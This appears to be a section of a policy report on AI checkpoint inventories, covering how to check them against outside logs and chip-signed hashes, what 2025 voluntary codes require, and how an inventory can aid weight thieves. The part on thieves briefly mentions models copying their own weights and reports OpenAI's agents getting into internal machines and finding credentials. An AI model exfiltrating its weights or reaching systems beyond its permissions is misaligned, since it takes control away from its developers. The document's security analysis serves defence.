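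Storage and training logs are the best way to test whether a checkpoint inventory is complete. If a training program was set to save every 1,000 steps and the inventory goes from step 41,000 to step 43,000, an examiner can ask what happened to the checkpoint for step 42,000. A cloud company's storage bills may show files that the inventory lacks, and compute totals may suggest that a whole training run is missing. Logs from an outside company are more convincing than the developer's own, which the developer could have edited.

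*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on Shavit's idea of snapshots taken by AI chips. A chip could store just a signed hash of the weights in its memory, so that nobody could alter the hash unnoticed. The paper estimates that this is one to five years away. Each chip holds only part of a large model, so the inventory would need hashes of the same parts to compare against. The paper also proposes that a data centre trusted by both sides repeat portions of the training.

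For a serious accusation, a sealed comparison and a check of outside logs would complement each other. The outside logs matter even more if the developer made no commitments before the dispute.

### What current codes ask for

Two voluntary codes from 2025 ask developers to keep inventories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. For unreleased weights, it asks signatories to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where the weights are stored, and to have alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. The registry would cover the location of copies, which is one of the hardest parts of an inventory.

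The code's security appendix doesn't mention hashes, parent checkpoints or fingerprints. It calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public, so many older checkpoints may fall outside the registry.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for version control, a "comprehensive inventory" of assets and an audit trail covering each model's lifecycle. It says developers should publish hashes for components they share, which would help identify a partner's leaked copy but not an unreleased checkpoint. The code also has a principle on the disposal of data and models. The government wrote it as a basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

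The inventory provisions of the two codes do not require a developer to publish its inventory, let outsiders search it, or deposit hashes of unreleased checkpoints. Investigators can therefore infer from a company's signature that it has promised to keep some of the relevant records, but they cannot infer that those records are complete.

OpenAI's late shutdown of one little-used checkpoint in July 2026 suggests that even an experienced developer can lose track.

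### A map for thieves

An inventory that lists every copy, its location and everyone with access would be very useful to a thief, who needs only one poorly protected copy. The fingerprints stored in the inventory, like those in a registry, could also help the thief disguise the model. Keeping old checkpoints for investigators creates more files to steal.

AI agents add to this risk. The EU code's insider threats include models that copy their own weights. OpenAI's agents got into some of the company's internal machines, so they might have been able to reach an inventory on the same network.

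Developers can reduce the danger by splitting the inventory into three systems, one for hashes and parents, one for locations and access rights, and one for fingerprints and mark keys. No single employee or program should be able to read all three. Each system should log every search in a place its users can't edit. Outside bodies need only the dated commitments, which reveal nothing about locations.

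Giving up the inventory would be a poor security measure, because a determined intruder can still find weights by searching the network, as the agents found credentials. Without an inventory, a developer may also not know which copies are unprotected. The case for keeping the full weights of old checkpoints is weaker. A checkpoint is worth keeping only if the chance that it will matter in an investigation justifies the work of guarding it, and a developer could reasonably decide that most of the 154 checkpoints in a run like Pythia's don't meet that standard.
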